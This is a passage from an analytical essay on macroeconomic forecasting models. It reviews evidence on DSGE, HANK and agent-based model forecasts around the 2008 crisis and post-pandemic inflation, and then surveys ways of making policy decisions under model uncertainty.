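Central banks began to take DSGE forecasts seriously because of a model by Frank Smets and Raf Wouters. In this model, prices, wages, consumption and investment adjust slowly, and there is no financial sector. Edge and Gürkaynak (2010) tested it in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* They took 104 dates between 1992 and 2004 on which the Federal Reserve's staff had completed a forecast, and re-estimated the model for each date using only the figures available then. Statistical agencies revise GDP for years afterwards, so later figures would have given the model an unfair advantage. The forecasts ran as far as 2006. They compared the model's forecasts with the staff's own forecast, the Greenbook, which relies on judgement and a great deal of extra information. They also compared them with forecasts from a statistical model that predicts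 seven data series from their values over the previous four quarters.

Judged by the typical size of its errors, the DSGE model beat both rivals almost everywhere. The Greenbook did better only on inflation in the very near term. Earlier studies had stopped at this kind of comparison, but Edge and Gürkaynak also asked how good the winner was. They fitted the line

actual value = a + b × forecast + error

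to each set of forecasts. For a good forecast, a is zero, b is one and the errors are small, so that the forecasts account for most of the variation in what happened. The table gives the percentage they accounted for.

| Forecast | Current quarter | Next quarter | Three quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, DSGE model | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Inflation, statistical model | 17 | 3 | 4 |
| Inflation, Greenbook | 48 | 8 | 2 |
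| GDP growth, DSGE model | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| GDP growth, statistical model | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GDP growth, Greenbook | 13 | 1 | 0 |

These results are very poor, except for the Greenbook's estimate of current inflation. For the DSGE model's inflation forecasts three quarters ahead, b was about 0.2, so when the model predicted inflation one point higher than usual, inflation turned out only a fifth of a point higher on average. Someone who had forecast the period's average for every quarter would have done about as well as any of the three methods, and often better, though the comparison is a little unfair because nobody in 1992 knew what that average would be. The errors were also large. Six quarters ahead, the 95% range for the DSGE model's forecast of annual inflation was 3.6 points wide, so a forecast of 2% was compatible with anything from about 0.2% to 3.8%.

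Edge and Gürkaynak do not conclude that the model was wrong. Suppose a central bank wants 2% inflation and its forecast for next year is 3%. It raises interest rates until the forecast is back at 2%. If it does this well, inflation departs from 2% only because of unforeseen shocks, which even a correct model can't forecast. A crude and wrong model, in which inflation is 2% plus random noise, forecasts equally well. Forecasts from a calm period therefore can't distinguish good models from bad ones, and a model that forecasts badly in such a period might still be a sensible guide to policy.

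This argument is persuasive, though Edge and Gürkaynak admit that their model doesn't strictly imply unpredictable inflation, and they did not work out how much predictability it does imply. Central banks had come to trust the model partly because it beat its rivals in these same calm years, but if the argument is right, that record was little evidence that the model described the economy correctly.

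When Edge and Gürkaynak extended the test to 2010, all the methods first missed the recession and then missed how deep it would be. Professional forecasters improved as each quarter came closer, because they could read monthly statistics and the news. The models had only past quarterly data, and at the worst of the crisis they predicted deeply negative interest rates. Edge and Gürkaynak expected the next generation of models to include a financial sector and explain the recession better. They thought the real test would be the first business cycle after those models were built.

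### How a financial friction works

The main addition was the financial friction from Bernanke, Gertler and Gilchrist's 1999 model. Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide (2014), in *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models*, set out a version of it. Entrepreneurs buy machines and buildings, partly with their own money and partly with bank loans. Some have bad luck and can't repay. Banks don't know in advance who these will be, so they pool the loans and charge every borrower a spread above the rate they pay depositors. The spread depends on how much of their own money the borrowers have at stake and on how risky their projects are. In simplified form,

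change in spread = ζ × change in log(value of capital / net worth) + change in risk

where net worth is what borrowers own minus what they owe, and ζ measures how strongly the spread responds to their indebtedness.

Entrepreneurs with capital worth 100 and debts of 60 have a net worth of 40. If the price of capital falls by 10%, their capital is worth 90 but they still owe 60, so their net worth falls by a quarter, to 30. The ratio of capital to net worth rises from 2.5 to 3, and if ζ is 0.05, the spread widens by about 0.9 percentage points. Borrowing then costs more, so entrepreneurs invest less. Weaker demand for capital lowers its price again, which further reduces their net worth and widens the spread. A sudden rise in risk starts the same process by widening the spread directly.

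If ζ is zero and risk never changes, the model reduces to the ordinary one without the friction. The friction also lets economists use financial data. Every quarter, they can feed in the spread, measured as the gap between interest rates on medium-grade corporate bonds and on government bonds. The model can trace how financial stress reaches the rest of the economy, but it doesn't explain why the stress began, because sudden changes in risk come from outside the model.

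### Three dates in the crisis

Del Negro and Schorfheide (2012), in *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting*, went back to three dates in the crisis and compared forecasts from three variants of the Smets-Wouters model with the Blue Chip consensus, the average forecast of about fifty banks, companies and consultancies. The first variant had no financial friction, and the second had the friction and data on credit spreads. The third also used the spread and the central bank's interest rate for the quarter that had just ended, whose GDP figures were not yet out. Growth rates here are for a single quarter, so 0.5% is about 2% a year.

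On October 10, 2007, two months after trouble began in the financial markets, the Blue Chip forecasters expected growth of 0.5% a quarter or more. All three variants forecast lower growth. The one without the friction put growth in early 2008 barely above zero, and the other two put it slightly lower still. According to the 2012 paper, the variants with the friction gave at least a 50% chance that the economy would shrink in any given quarter, but a blog post on the same work by Del Negro, Herbst and Schorfheide puts the figure for one of these variants at above 25%. The models predicted the slowdown of that winter but not the collapse that followed. The fall in output at the end of 2008 was outside the 90% probability range of even the variants with the friction.

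As of July 10, 2008, the Blue Chip forecasters and the variant without the friction both forecast a weak 2008 with no fall in output, then a rebound in 2009. The variants with the friction predicted roughly zero growth for the last quarter of 2008 and no strong rebound. Their 90% range extended low enough to almost include the actual figure.

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. The next table compares the estimates each method would have given on January 10, 2009, for growth in the last quarter of 2008.

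| Method | Growth in the last quarter of 2008 |
|---|---|
| No friction | 0.5% |
| Friction, spreads up to September | 0% |
| Friction, spreads up to December | about −1.3% |
| Blue Chip consensus | about −1.3% |
| Actual | about −1.7% |

The two variants with the friction had the same equations, but only one used the average spread for the fourth quarter. Lehman failed just two weeks before the end of the third quarter, so that quarter's average hardly showed the panic. The fourth-quarter average did, and anyone could calculate it as soon as December ended, weeks before the first GDP estimate. Adding it lowered the model's estimate by more than a point, which brought it in line with that of forecasters who had followed the crisis in the news.

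Del Negro, Herbst and Schorfheide call this "a small achievement," which seems about right. The quarter was already over, so the model was estimating the recent past. They also ran the exercise years later, when economists knew that credit spreads had mattered. Still, the exercise shows that part of the model's apparent failure came from leaving out data that were already public.

### After the stress, not before it

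The 2014 paper tests what the same kind of model would have predicted for the following years. The economists used only ingredients that were public before 2008, deliberately leaving out mechanisms invented in response to the crisis. They fitted the model to data from 1964 to the third quarter of 2008, added the interest rate and the credit spread for the fourth quarter, and ran the forecast to 2012. The model predicted a sharp fall in output, about as large as the real one, and then a very slow recovery. Its forecast for the level of output in autumn 2012, almost four years ahead, was very close.

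The model also got inflation roughly right, which some prominent economists had thought such models could not do. They argued that with so many people out of work, a model that ties inflation to spare capacity should have predicted falling prices. An older type of equation, which predicts inflation from unemployment and past inflation, did predict about −2% a year when Del Negro and colleagues used the actual unemployment figures. The DSGE model kept inflation near 1% because its firms set prices based on the costs they expect over several years, and they expect the central bank to revive the economy and bring costs back up.

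The model's success with inflation is less convincing than its success with output. It badly overpredicted firms' costs, which are supposed to drive inflation. Del Negro and colleagues reply that the inflation forecast falls only modestly when they put in the actual costs. But this depends on prices being very sticky, with firms reconsidering them only every 7.7 quarters on average. Christiano and his co-authors gave a similar figure, two years, as an example of one that price records should make modellers doubt. The 2014 paper answers that firms in the model also adjust their prices automatically every quarter in line with past inflation, and that other assumptions could have the same effect.

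Storm's charge of "back-casting" applies only in part. Nobody invented this friction to explain 2008, but by 2014 economists knew which of the many published models to pick. The New York Fed's real-time forecasts avoid this problem. *DSGE Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (Cai, Del Negro and colleagues, 2018) collects those from March 2011 to March 2016, when the bank's model already included the friction. The model's errors on growth were about the same as those of the Blue Chip consensus. Early in 2011, the Fed's policymakers projected a fairly quick recovery, with growth above 4%. The model predicted a slow one and was much closer to what happened through 2013. It was less accurate on inflation, which it tended to underpredict in the later years.

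To test whether the friction accounted for the model's better forecasts, Cai and colleagues ran the model with and without it on the data available at each date. Without it, the errors on growth were considerably larger, because that version explained the recession mostly by shocks that fade quickly and so predicted a strong rebound. When none came, it attributed the shortfall to another temporary shock and predicted a rebound again. In the version with the friction, a financial shock holds growth down for almost three years. This version also correctly predicted a fast recovery from the 1982 recession, which it attributed largely to other causes such as high interest rates, so it does not simply predict slow recoveries every time. The comparison is the best evidence that the friction captures something real, although it covers the aftermath of a single crisis and includes only about twenty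 forecasts, which overlap in time.

### The cost in ordinary times

Adding the financial friction did not improve forecasts in general. Del Negro and Schorfheide compared year-ahead forecasts from the early 1990s to 2011 and found that the version without the friction was more accurate on average. The version with it was more accurate only during the financial crisis.

Kolasa and Rubaszek (2014), in *Forecasting with DSGE models with financial frictions*, found much the same with a slightly different set of models. They compared a basic model with two extensions, one that added the friction between banks and firms and one that added households borrowing against the value of their homes. From 1990 to the autumn of 2007, neither extension consistently improved forecasts. Both made the uncertainty estimates worse, because the basic model's forecast ranges were already too wide and the frictions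 generally widened them further.

In the thirteen quarters from late 2007 to the end of 2010, the housing version did much better than the basic model. A year ahead, the basic model's forecasts for the level of output were on average 3.4% too high. With the housing friction the figure was 0.9%, but with the friction for firms it was 3.5%. This result is hard to reconcile with the New York Fed's work. One difference is that Kolasa and Rubaszek did not give their models the spread for the current quarter, which had made so much difference in January 2009. The housing model also had the advantage that the crisis happened to begin with mortgages. A forecaster preparing for a financial crisis in 2006 would have had to guess which friction to add.

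Economists in 2008 therefore had a usable model of a financial slump but weren't using it. That year the New York Fed adopted a larger DSGE model that had no financial friction, and it added one only in 2010. Cai and colleagues write that the bank's economists by then felt the change was "overdue." Adding the friction earlier would probably not have helped much before Lehman failed, since all the variants missed the collapse. It could have helped from the beginning of 2009, when governments and central banks had to judge how long the slump would last.

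There was some reason to leave the friction out, however. Anyone who chose models by their average forecasting record would have preferred the version without it, since crises are too rare to affect an average much. That makes the average record a poor basis for deciding which models to keep, though it is a reasonable one for choosing which model to use in an ordinary year.

### The Bank of England's inflation miss

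The inflation that followed the pandemic tested the forecasts of another central bank, the Bank of England. The Bank builds its forecasts around a DSGE model named COMPASS, but its staff also use statistical models, more specialized models and their own judgement. Its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (January 2026), published in response to an outside review, examines its forecasts over the past decade.

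In August 2021, the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4% at the end of that year and then return gradually to its 2% target. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022. For the last quarter of 2022, the forecast was 8.2 percentage points too low.

The Bank's forecasts take energy prices and interest rates as given, mostly from market expectations, so the staff could later rerun the August 2021 forecast with the actual energy prices. Wholesale gas prices rose by more than 600% over 2021 and 2022. For the third quarter of 2022, the Bank had assumed a gas price 77% below the actual one. Correcting the energy prices accounts for about 4 points, or half of the miss. Higher export prices in other countries explain almost 1 point more under the Bank's usual assumptions. The staff attribute a further 2 points to these prices feeding through to British shops more quickly and more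 fully than usual.

Most of the peak error thus came from events that the Bank could hardly have foreseen, above all Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But the breakdown makes the forecasting system look somewhat better than it was. The energy calculation uses a version of COMPASS that the Bank improved after the episode, and the staff estimated the extra 2 points afterwards because the usual assumptions explained too little.

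The Bank of England also compared its forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with four alternatives: an equation that predicts each variable only from its own past, a larger statistical model, COMPASS without any judgement, and the average of outside forecasters. The Bank concludes that none of them would have outperformed it, which is fair overall, but there are exceptions. For unemployment a year ahead, the simple equation's errors were about 20% smaller than the Bank's. For inflation two and three years ahead, the simple equation did as well as the Bank, and COMPASS without judgement had errors about 10% smaller, though again in the version with the later improvements. Edge and Gürkaynak's point that the calm years before 2007 offered little to forecast does not apply to this more turbulent period.

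The Bank found it harder to explain why inflation stayed high after the peak. Its two-year-ahead forecasts made since August 2021 were too low on average, by nearly 2 points for inflation and nearly 3 points for wage growth. Energy prices can't be the reason, because they fell faster than the Bank had assumed in most of the forecasts from that first year, which should have made inflation lower than forecast. The staff think inflation stayed high in large part because workers asked for higher pay after prices rose, and firms raised prices again to cover it. In one model, this effect was nearly 1 point in late 2023. Workers may also have become less willing to accept cuts in real pay, or firms quicker to pass on their costs. The Bank's core models are linear, so they can't represent people behaving differently once inflation is high.

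American economists looking back at 2008 could find a published model that, with the right data, gave roughly the right path for output. The Bank found no such model for persistent inflation in its comparison. All the alternative models underpredicted inflation and wages after 2020 much as the Bank did, which suggests that forecasters lacked a good model of this episode rather than overlooking one. This evidence is limited because the Bank tested only a few alternatives and acknowledges that more specialized models might have done better in certain periods.

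## How were the models rebuilt?

Adding financial frictions to a DSGE model changed how borrowing works but usually kept the model's other idealizations. Some economists have since replaced the representative agent with many households that differ in income and wealth. More recently, some have tried to do without rational expectations. Agent-based modellers go furthest, simulating people who don't optimize and markets where supply need not equal demand.

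### Many households instead of one

When a central bank cuts interest rates, households may spend more for two reasons. Saving pays less, so they may decide to spend sooner, which economists call the direct effect. And if spending rises, firms need more workers, whose higher incomes raise spending again. This is the indirect effect. Kaplan, Moll and Violante (2018), in *Monetary Policy According to HANK*, worked out how much each contributes. In a simple model with a representative agent,

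direct share = η / (η + ρ)

where η is the speed at which the interest rate returns to normal and ρ is the household's discount rate, its impatience, both per quarter. With realistic values of 0.5 and 0.005, the direct effect makes up 99% of the response. The much larger Smets-Wouters model gives 99% too.

The indirect effect is tiny because this household hardly reacts to a temporary change in income. If it receives an unexpected $500, it spends a fraction ρ of the money, or $2.50, in the next quarter. Studies of American tax rebates in 2001 and 2008 suggest that real households spent 15–25% of the money on non-durable goods within a quarter, or $75 to $125 of $500. This is probably because between a quarter and a third of American households have almost no money they can easily access.

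Kaplan and his co-authors built this into a heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) model, where "New Keynesian" means that prices adjust slowly. Households in it face income losses they can't insure against, and they can save in two accounts. One is easy to use and earns 2% a year. The other, which stands for houses, pensions and businesses, earns 5.7%, but moving money in or out is costly. Many households therefore own a fair amount and still live from one payday to the next. About 30% have nothing in the first account, and two-thirds of those own something in the second. On average, households in the model spend 16% of an unexpected $500 within a quarter, which is close to the evidence from rebates.

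The economists then simulated a surprise cut in interest rates that fades over about six quarters. The table breaks down the rise in consumption over the first year.

| Source | Share of the rise in consumption |
|---|---|
| The lower interest rate itself | 19% |
| Higher labour income | 51% |
| Government transfers | 32% |
| Share prices and returns on the second account | −2% |

The transfers arise because the government pays less interest on its debt and, in this version, passes what it saves on to households. Even households with some savings respond little to the rate itself, because they lose interest income and can't plan far ahead when they may run short of money later. Total consumption still rises almost 50% more than in comparable representative-agent models.

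A central bank that relied on the older model would misjudge the size of a rate cut's effect only moderately, but it would be wrong about what the effect depends on. In the HANK model, a rate cut works mainly if firms hire and the government passes on its savings, and the bank controls neither. In *Research Agenda*, Moll (2020) wrote that such models already seemed to influence policy, citing the Federal Reserve's new framework of that year as an example.

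The HANK model only partly answers Stiglitz's objection to the representative agent. Its households can borrow, but the model subtracts each mortgage from the value of the house. It therefore treats a family with a $500,000 house and a $450,000 mortgage the same as one that owns $50,000 of property outright. If house prices fall by 10%, the first family loses its entire $50,000 and the second loses $5,000, a difference that mattered a great deal in 2008. The rate cut is also a one-time surprise, after which there is no uncertainty about the economy as a whole. The model can show how a fall in incomes spreads through spending, but it can't explain why a crisis starts or how people behave when they fear one.

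### Moll's argument against rational expectations

Moll explains in his later essay that rational expectations make it difficult to add that uncertainty. Households in these models care about wages and interest rates, not about who owns what. But they can't forecast tomorrow's wages and interest rates from today's alone.

Two hypothetical economies each have ten households and total wealth of 100, which firms use as capital, so both start with the same interest rate. In the first, every household owns 10, while in the second, one household owns everything. If there is no new income and every household with wealth spends 5 and saves the rest, next year the first economy has capital of 50 and the second has 95. Interest rates are lower where capital is plentiful, so the second economy now has the lower rate.

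A household with rational expectations must therefore forecast the whole distribution of wealth, which requires knowing how all other households will save after every possible economic shock. If an economist approximates the distribution with 100,000 numbers, the household must track all of them to forecast one wage and one interest rate. Mathematicians call this problem the "Master equation," and some have nicknamed it the "Monster equation." Moll finds it implausible that people solve it when they think about taking out a mortgage.

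Most HANK modellers avoid the Monster equation by assuming a one-time surprise, as Kaplan and his co-authors did, or by using a linear approximation. Either method removes the difficulty of forecasting prices but also removes crises from the model. Moll gives the example of an economy with two resting points, one normal and one depressed. It stays near the normal one for years, until bad shocks push it to the depressed one, where it can get stuck for a while. A linear approximation around the normal point leaves out the depressed one, so it always predicts a return to normal. Moll warns that his field risks repeating the mistake it made before 2008. Another method has households forecast average wealth instead of the whole distribution, but Moll knows of no evidence that anyone predicts interest rates that way.

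He proposes that households in the models should forecast prices directly. The difficulty is deciding how they do it, because, as the economist Thomas Sargent put it, there is "an infinite number of ways to be wrong." Moll sets three criteria for a replacement:

1. It must make the models easier to compute. This rules out several popular theories of biased expectations, which start from the rational forecast and then distort it, because someone still has to calculate the rational forecast.
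2. It must fit the evidence on what people expect. Surveys find that people disagree widely, whereas under rational expectations everyone has the same beliefs.
3. Beliefs must depend on how the economy behaves. They should be roughly right in familiar conditions and should respond when policy changes, or the Lucas critique applies again.

One option is to take expectations from surveys and calculate the prices that balance markets given those beliefs. This is realistic and easy to compute, but past surveys don't show what people would expect under a new policy. Researchers can ask about hypothetical policies, though they need a new survey for each one.

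Learning is more promising on the third criterion. Suppose the farmers in Muth's crop market expect the average of all past prices, starting with the year of the bad harvest. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9 as before, the price runs 1, −0.9, −0.045, so the swings almost vanish by the third period. In the cobweb market the third price was 0.81. The swings die out even when γ is 1.1, a value at which the cobweb's swings keep growing. The farmers end up close to rational expectations without any theory of the market. In more complicated economies, learning can be very slow, and if conditions keep changing it may never converge.

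Moll also suggests reinforcement learning, the method by which AI systems learned to play Go. An agent begins with a guess about how good each situation is, acts, and sees what reward it gets and where it ends up. It then corrects the guess:

new value = old value + step × (reward + d × value of next situation − old value)

where d, as in the household's problem, makes the future count for less. The agent never needs to know the probabilities that govern its world. Moll expects the resulting beliefs to be close to rational, so they may not fit the survey evidence without some changes.

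Moll and three co-authors have since put this idea into practice in *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In their method, households know their own budgets and income risks but learn about prices from simulated histories. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the closest earlier method still gave households the whole distribution, while this one gives them only prices. The new method solves a HANK model with economy-wide shocks in about three minutes on one graphics processor. It solves another model, which no team in a comparison project around 2010 could solve, in about 75 seconds.

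In one standard model, the results closely match those under rational expectations. This gives Friedman's "as if" defence some of the support it lacked, because households in the model get close to the rational outcome through experience alone. But they can learn from as many simulated histories as the computer can run, while a real household lives through only one. That history may include a single financial crisis, so the household's beliefs about crises are likely to be its least accurate. Yang and colleagues say their method meets the first and third criteria but not the second, and they don't offer it as a realistic account of human learning. They see financial crises as a promising application but have not modelled one yet. The method reduces a major obstacle to modelling crises with many households, but the harder question of what people believe in a crisis remains open.

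### Models without optimization

Agent-based models typically drop both optimization and balanced markets, which Moll wants to keep. The modeller gives each simulated person and firm simple rules, and a computer simulates how they interact. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) traces the first data-based model of this kind for a whole economy to 1974, but for decades agent-based models were mostly theoretical.

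*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) simulates Austria at full scale, with millions of people and firms in 62 industries. Every quarter, firms forecast growth and inflation and set their prices and output. Customers choose sellers at random, but are more likely to choose firms that are large or charge low prices. Some firms may be left with unsold stock, and some customers may find nothing left to buy. When a firm goes bankrupt, its suppliers and workers lose income and the bank may have to lend less, which can bankrupt other firms.

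To test the model, the economists started it from the actual state of Austria's economy in each of 39 quarters and averaged 500 runs. They compared its forecasts for 2010 to 2019 with those of a Smets-Wouters-style DSGE model and a simple equation that predicts each variable from its last value. The table shows the percentage by which each model's typical error was smaller (+) or larger (−) than the simple equation's.

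| | DSGE, one year ahead | Agent-based, one year ahead | DSGE, three years ahead | Agent-based, three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | −8.2 | −5.5 | +3.7 | −2.7 |
| Inflation | −9.6 | +1.5 | −14.9 | +0.2 |
| Household consumption | +30.5 | −2.0 | +49.0 | +19.7 |
| Investment | −10.5 | −4.6 | +0.4 | −5.7 |

For GDP, consumption and investment, none of these differences is statistically significant. The DSGE model was clearly worse only at forecasting interest rates, where its errors were about three times as large as the simple equation's. Poledna and his co-authors rightly conclude that their model can compete with the standard ones, but neither their model nor the DSGE model reliably beat the simple equation. They also report that their model's GDP errors were smaller than a larger statistical model's, by 26% a year ahead and 49% three years ahead. Those differences are not significant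 either, and the simple equation beat the larger model by about as much.

The model probably matches the simple equation closely because its simulated firms forecast with equations of the same kind and plan their output accordingly. If they expect growth to continue, they produce more, and growth does continue. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) tested a model from the same group across 38 countries and found that its typical inflation errors were also within 4% of a simple equation's. The paper's own agent-based model, which was fitted more closely to data, did better than both on every variable in 33 of the 38 countries. This is better evidence that such models can improve forecasts.

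Critics of agent-based models mainly object that dropping optimization leaves modellers too many free choices. An optimizing household has one best action, but a rule of thumb can take any form, and a modeller with enough rules and parameters can reproduce almost any pattern in the data. Poledna and colleagues accept that earlier models had this problem. They reply that they built their model around public data, used detailed data to set the parameters of the behavioural rules, made agents learn the best simple forecasting equation instead of choosing one for them, and judged the model by its out-of-sample forecasts.

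These replies address the numbers in the model better than the form of its rules. For example, the model's households in late 2010 spend 94% of their expected income on consumption because that is the share in the national accounts. Presumably they would also spend about $470 of a one-time $500 rebate, several times what American households spent on non-durable goods in the first quarter. Lucas objected to this kind of coefficient. The HANK model handles this much better because its households decide what to do with the money.

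Agent-based models have the advantage of needing no linear approximation. Hommes and Poledna, in *Forecasting economic crises*, argue that linearizing a DSGE model suppresses the feedback loops through which crises emerge, even when the model has financial frictions. In an agent-based model, a chain of bankruptcies can build up without anyone solving for an equilibrium. But in the Austrian model, internally generated fluctuations are usually moderate, and the economy settles onto a growth path without a large outside shock. The model's test period also falls between the financial crisis and the pandemic.

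Hommes and Poledna have since built a model of the euro area to study forecasts of the Great Recession, the debt crisis that followed and the pandemic. Storm's charge of "back-casting" is relevant here too, because they designed the model after all three events had occurred. The Bank of Canada and the Bank of Italy also have agent-based models, according to *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026). If the two central banks publish real-time forecasts, as the New York Fed did with its DSGE model, the next crisis will be a fairer test.

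## How do economists decide when they distrust every model?

The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee have to set an interest rate eight times a year, whether or not they trust any of their models. Economists have developed ways to make such decisions depend less on one model being right. Most of these ideas are older than the 2008 crisis, and the main change since then is that more institutions use them. For several of them, there is still little evidence that they improve decisions.

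### Smaller doses

In 1967 the economist William Brainard asked how strongly a policymaker should act if he doesn't know how strong his policy is. Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, works through the answer. Suppose inflation is heading for 2 points above its target. Each unit of tighter policy lowers it by μ points on average, but the true effect varies around μ with a standard deviation of σ. If the harm is the square of the miss, then

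expected loss = (gap − μ × dose)² + σ² × dose²

plus a constant for shocks that nobody can foresee. The term in σ is risk that the policy itself creates, and it grows with the dose. The loss is smallest at

dose = μ × gap/(μ² + σ²)

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the best dose is 1.6. A dose of 2 would hit the target on average, but its expected loss is 1. The dose of 1.6 misses by 0.4 on average, but its expected loss is only 0.8.

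This argument for caution applies only to uncertainty about the policy's effect. If the policymaker knows the effect exactly and is unsure only about other shocks to the economy, σ is zero and he should act as though his best forecast were certain. Brainard said so, but people often cite his result as a general rule for uncertain times. Mario Draghi, as president of the European Central Bank, explained a 2019 decision by saying that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps." The rule was in use before the crisis too. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty*, from 1999, describes staff work that started from Brainard's result.

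Caution is wrong when the policymaker doesn't know how long shocks last. In another of Barlevy's examples, the central bank sees last quarter's shock and must act before it knows how much of it will carry over into this quarter. Suppose the share that carries over is either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal probability. Uncertainty leads a bank that minimizes its expected loss to act more strongly, offsetting 0.82 of the shock rather than the average share of 0.7. Offsetting 0.7 would be off by 0.2 in either case, but shocks pile up when 0.9 of each carries over, so their variance is about four times as large and the same error causes about four times the loss.

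Central banks faced this kind of uncertainty after 2021, when inflation outlasted their forecasts. *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence* (Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen, 2024) estimates a DSGE model of the euro area and concludes that central banks should raise interest rates earlier when they are very uncertain about wages, profits and prices. A bank that followed Brainard's advice out of habit would have raised them later. The Boston Fed's *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications* also finds that uncertainty in general favours neither gradual nor aggressive policy.

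Brainard's mathematics is sound, but nobody has shown that central banks did better by following it. Using it well requires knowing which part of the model to distrust, and central banks often don't know this.

### Preparing for the worst model

Brainard's policymaker is unsure about the effect of his policy but knows σ, so he can calculate an expected loss. For events with little precedent, such as a financial collapse, he may have no probabilities to work with. A worst-case rule needs none. It picks the action whose result is least bad across a set of rival models. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed such rules in 1950, and in 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a version of them a foundation in people's preferences. In their theory, known as maxmin expected utility, a person has a whole set of probability distributions instead of one, and chooses the action a that gives

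max over a of [ min over P in the set of E_P U(a) ]

where E_P U(a) is the expected utility of a if the probabilities are P. Their starting point was an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg had described, in which most people prefer a lottery with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when the prizes are the same. Nobody who assigns fixed probabilities to everything would consistently choose that way.

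Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought a related method, robust control, into macroeconomics from engineering. Engineers had found that controls designed for a supposedly correct model sometimes performed much worse than they should. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, start from one approximate model and imagine a malevolent opponent who can tamper with it. In simplified form, the economy moves according to

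next state = A × state + B × policy + C × (shock + w)

where w is the opponent's distortion. The policymaker looks for the policy that solves

V(state) = max over policy, min over w of { −loss + (θ/2) × w² + d × E[V(next state)] }

where V is the value of being in a given state and d discounts the future. The opponent wants V to be low, but the term with θ makes large distortions expensive for him. If θ is infinite, he leaves the model alone and the problem becomes an ordinary one. A lower θ gives him more room and leads to a policy that guards against worse errors. Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing θ by asking how easily a statistician could tell the distorted model from the original, so that the policymaker guards against errors that his data could not have revealed. They tried this in a small model of an open economy. The robust policies did worse than the ordinary one if the model was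 right, but better under the distortions they were meant to withstand.

The main objection is that these rules base policy on the worst model imagined, which can produce strange results. In Brainard's problem, if the effect of a unit of policy lies somewhere between 0.01 and 1.99, with no probabilities attached, the dose that minimizes the worst-case loss for a gap of 2 is 2. That dose closes the whole gap if the true effect is 1. If the range is slightly wider, from −0.01 to 2.01, the policy might very slightly backfire, and the recommended dose drops to zero. Under this wider range, doing nothing lowers the worst-case loss only to 4, from about 4.08 with a dose of 2. Barlevy, who is otherwise fairly sympathetic to robust control, writes that it can have a "tail-wagging-the-dog aspect."

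His partial defence is that without probabilities, nobody is entitled to call the worst case unlikely. He gives the example of a hiker who wakes up in a dense forest, exactly one mile from a straight road, and has forgotten which way it lies. The path with the best worst case guarantees that he reaches the road within about 6.4 miles, though other paths are shorter on average if all directions are equally likely. The hiker's situation determines his set of possibilities, but an economist has to decide which models to include, and that decision often changes the recommended policy.

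In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), the economist Christopher Sims complained that early applications of minimax to monetary policy examined small errors in a model's coefficients but took its most doubtful assumptions for granted. One of his examples was the danger of falling prices and an interest rate stuck near zero, where the central bank would lose much of its control. The models ignored the fact that interest rates can't fall far below zero. A policymaker who had used them to prepare for the worst would not have prepared for what happened in December 2008, when the Federal Reserve cut its rate almost to zero and kept it there for seven years.

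Sims also warned that someone who assumes a new worst case for each decision can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. He thought worst-case calculations had a more modest use in drawing policymakers' attention to possibilities they had neglected. Policymakers could then decide whether those possibilities were credible.

Central banks made little use of these rules, and Barlevy found only limited references to them in monetary policy circles in 2009. He thinks this was partly because the early results ran against Brainard's advice. For example, most of the robust policies in Onatski and Stock's *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model* (2000) are more aggressive than the ordinary best policy. Barlevy shows that this aggressiveness came from the kinds of uncertainty economists had chosen to study, such as how long shocks last, not from the worst-case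 method itself.

### One rule in several economies

Instead of inventing distortions of a single model, economists can take models that their colleagues actually use and try the same policy in each. Levin, Wieland and Williams (1999), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, did this with four models of the American economy, one of them built by the Federal Reserve's staff. A simple policy rule looks like this:

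interest rate = ρ × last quarter's rate + α × inflation + β × output gap

where the output gap is the distance between output and its normal level. If ρ is 1, the central bank moves the rate up or down from wherever it was last quarter. Rules of this type did essentially as well as more complicated ones within each model. Levin and colleagues also found that a good rule of this type from one model came very close to the best possible result in the other three. The complicated rules, which they could tune to the details of one model, typically did poorly in the others.

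But all four models assumed rational expectations. In *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, Kuester and Wieland (2005) ran a similar test on four models from the European Central Bank, including one in which people base their expectations mostly on the past. In that model, some rules with ρ at or near 1 were disastrous. When people foresee that the bank will keep raising its rate until inflation falls, they adjust at once and the bank needs to do little. If they look only at the past, inflation falls late, and the bank keeps tightening for too long.

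Kuester and Wieland took the best rule for one of the forward-looking models, assuming a central bank that puts no weight on output, and tried it in the other models. In the Smets-Wouters model, losses were only 9% higher than under that model's own best rule. In another forward-looking model they were 161% higher, and in the backward-looking model the economy became explosive. A rule tuned to the backward-looking model could also fail, because it sometimes reacted too weakly to anchor people's expectations in a forward-looking economy. The American test therefore showed less than it seemed to, because agreement among four models is little evidence for an assumption they all share.

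Kuester and Wieland also compared a worst-case rule with one that minimizes the average loss across the four models, weighted equally. Relative to the second rule, each 1% reduction in the worst-case loss raised the average loss by roughly 1%, and no rule could reduce the worst-case loss by more than 7%. Averaging across models that really differed already provided most of the available protection.

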